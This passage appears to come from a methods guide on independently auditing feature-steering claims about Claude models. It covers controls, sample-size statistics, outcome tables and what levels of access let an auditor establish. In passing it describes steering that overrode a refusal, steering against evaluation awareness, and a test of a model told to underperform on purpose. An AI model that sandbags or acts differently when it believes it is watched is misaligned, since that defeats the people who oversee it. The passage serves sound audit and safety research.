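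The judge should come from a different developer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that most of the models grading Claude belong to the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Human ratings of a random sample of answers would test the judge further.

The auditor also needs a rule for counting garbled answers. Anthropic excluded garbled transcripts from its analysis of Sonnet 4.5, and excluding them can distort a rate. Suppose steering garbles 40 of 100 answers and the model misbehaves in 4 of the other 60. The misbehavior rate is 6.7% if the auditor drops the garbled answers and 4% if the auditor keeps them in the total. The auditor should report both rates and the number of garbled answers.

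A complete success rule for the Sonnet 4.5 claim might require that steering raises unethical actions by at least 5 percentage points over the unsteered model, that at least 95% of answers stay intact, and that no random feature does as well. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the auditor has to choose them before seeing any steered text.

The rule should apply only to the reported strength. The sweep, for example from a quarter of that strength to twice it in both directions, then shows how typical the result is. The "unsafe and risky code" feature shows why the sweep is useful, because testing this feature at a single strength could have suggested that it promotes misbehavior, prevents it or has no effect. For such a feature, the auditor should also count refusals separately. If the effect appears only at a strength that the developer did not report, the auditor should test it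 again on new prompts.

### Choosing the controls

Each control tests a different alternative explanation.

- **The unsteered model** shows what happens without any intervention. It should run through the same interface with the strength set to zero, in case the interface itself changes the output.
- **Random features** of equal length test whether any feature from the dictionary would do.
- **Random directions** of equal length test whether any large displacement would do. They are an easy control to beat, because in some open models they damaged text much less than feature directions did.
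- **A difference-in-means vector** tests whether the dictionary was necessary.
- **A prompt** tests whether steering was necessary.

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 experiment included the unsteered model and random features. It also included four vectors made from pairs of prompts, which are close to the difference-in-means control, although each used only one pair. For its later models, Anthropic made control vectors from pairs with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These are better controls than random directions for a vector made from prompts, because they come from real differences between texts.

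For evaluation awareness, the prompt could state that the situation is real. The auditor should try several wordings, because denying that the model is being tested may itself suggest a test.

Random features may still not be a strict enough control. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* reports a small test on a model whose system prompt told it to underperform. Steering with features related to evaluation awareness restored more of the model's performance than unrelated features did, but features for expertise or truthfulness restored about as much. It also warns that steering with the labeled features might only add "more targeted noise". An auditor could include control features that are close to the target in topic but should not produce the effect, such as features for fiction in a test of whether the model recognizes evaluations.

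### How many prompts

Answers vary from prompt to prompt, so a small test can miss a real effect. If the two conditions use separate sets of prompts, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations of the score. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$, which statisticians call 80% power. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, $n$ is $15.7 / 0.04$, or about 392 prompts per condition.

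By this formula, the 50 prompts in Louapre's strength sweep could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more between two strengths. Louapre indeed found the harmonic mean curve very noisy. The 400 prompts in his final evaluation were just enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

**Pairing by prompt** reduces the number. The auditor gives both conditions the same prompts and analyzes the difference in score on each one, which removes the variation due to some prompts being harder than others. If the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts, the auditor needs

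$$n = \frac{15.7\,(1 - \rho)}{d^2}$$

prompts. For a difference of 0.2, that is 196 prompts if the correlation is 0.5, and about 80 if it is 0.8. Pairing helps less with a score such as mentions of the Eiffel Tower, because the unsteered model scores zero on nearly every prompt.

Sampling more answers to each prompt is a poor substitute for adding prompts. Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions, or 240 in total. If half the variation in scores comes from differences between questions, those 240 answers give only about as much information as 15 independent ones.

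For a rare yes-or-no outcome, such as an unethical action, only the prompts on which the two conditions disagree are evidence of a difference. The unsteered Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, so the 8 or 9 such prompts with the best vector were all cases where only the steered model misbehaved. If steering made no difference, either condition would be equally likely to be the one that misbehaved on each of these prompts, and the probability of such a one-sided result would be $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 0.8%, for eight prompts and 0.4% for nine.

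Testing 14 vectors requires a stricter significance threshold, because each vector is another chance to get a positive result by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by 14, which gives 0.36%. The Sonnet 4.5 result narrowly misses this threshold, but chance is still an unlikely explanation because ten random features produced no unethical actions. An auditor who retested only the best vector, on new prompts, would need no correction. Testing all 14 at the corrected level with 80% power would take about 700 prompts per condition instead of 392.

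An auditor also needs enough random features. With only ten, the target feature would beat all of them by chance one time in eleven. Lowering that to one in twenty takes at least 19.

The test has 42 conditions: 19 random features, 19 random directions, the reported feature, a difference-in-means vector, a prompt and the unsteered model. At 392 prompts each, that is about 16,500 answers, or 8.4 million tokens if every answer runs to 512 tokens. That is a lot of text to grade with a judge model, but not a large job for a company that serves a popular chatbot.

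### Classifying the result

The auditor can then sort the result into one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Target effect | Coherence | Controls | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | At least the size set in advance | Within the limit | All weaker | The feature produces the effect on this model at this strength |
| Reproduced only with loss of coherence | At least the size set in advance | Below the limit | Any result | Steering changes the output but doesn't control it |
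| Reproduced but matched by a control | At least the size set in advance | Within the limit | At least one as strong | Depends on which control matched |
| Not reproduced | Too small or absent | Any result | Any result | Nothing at this strength |

If random features or directions match the target feature's effect, the feature's label does not explain that effect. If only the difference-in-means vector matches it, the model responds to the concept, but the dictionary was not needed to find the concept. If only the prompt matches it, steering has no practical advantage over prompting in that test.

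The auditor should report a result as "not reproduced" only if the confidence interval excludes an effect of the size set in advance. A test with too few prompts will often find no statistically significant difference even when the effect is real. For example, if an unethical action occurs in none of 100 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the interval includes both zero and the required effect, the test is inconclusive and needs more prompts.

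### What different levels of access can establish

The protocol assumes the auditor can do everything the developer did. But a developer might offer only an interface that takes a prompt, a feature number and a strength, and returns text. Golden Gate Claude was a limited version of this, with one feature at one undisclosed strength. A developer could also let the auditor read and edit activations on the developer's machines.

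| Question | Text from a steering interface | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behavior change with strength? | Yes | Yes |
| Does steering damage the text or other abilities? | Yes | Yes |
| Do random features have the same effect? | Only if the interface offers them | Yes |
| Do random directions or a difference-in-means vector have the same effect? | Only if the developer adds them | Yes |
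| How large is the displacement relative to the vector? | No | Yes |
| Was the feature active before steering? | No | Yes |
| Did the developer apply the operation it described? | No | Yes |

An auditor who can only query the model can test most claims about its behavior, but not claims about what causes that behavior, because a hidden instruction could produce the same text as a steered feature.

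Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a passage from the models' June 2026 system card about limiting help with frontier AI development. The measures included changing the user's prompt and applying steering vectors, and users would not have been able to see them. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours, after strong criticism. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models mentions the earlier description. Someone who read only the outputs could not have told which measure had changed them.

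If the interface also returned next-token probabilities, an auditor could partly check whether an effect comes from steering or from a hidden instruction. At very small steering strengths, the change in each token's log-probability should be roughly proportional to the strength, and steering two features together should produce roughly the sum of their separate effects. A hidden instruction is unlikely to reproduce this pattern for features the auditor picks at random. This proposal, too, is untested.

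An auditor with access to activations can subtract the vector before steering from the vector after steering and compare the difference with the stated formula. The auditor can also check that the model on the developer's machines is the public one by comparing their answers at temperature zero. Small numerical differences between servers could make some answers diverge even if the models are the same.

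### Why developers limit access

Anthropic keeps Claude 3 Sonnet's details secret for safety and competitive reasons, which also apply to steering access. Sharing even one feature's direction would reveal the length of the model's activation vector, which gives some information about the model's size. Sharing many activations would reveal much more, and a competitor might use them to train a model that imitates the original.

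A steering interface is also a safety risk, because anyone with open access could look for features that switch off refusals. Clamping the scam email feature overrode one of Claude's refusals, and steering against evaluation awareness made later models more willing to help with misuse. Developers therefore have good reason to limit access to vetted auditors and particular features, but less reason to refuse those auditors entirely.

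Cost is another obstacle. In its October 2024 study, even Anthropic avoided reading answer probabilities directly because of the engineering work.

Outsiders already test unreleased Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran others. Such an institute could run the protocol on the developer's machines and take away only the scores.

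Developers could also publish the size of the displacement as a fraction of the activation vector's length, without giving anyone access to the model. Outsiders could then use a comparable strength on an open model. Because the published number is only a ratio, it doesn't reveal the feature's activation, the typical vector length, or the size of the model.
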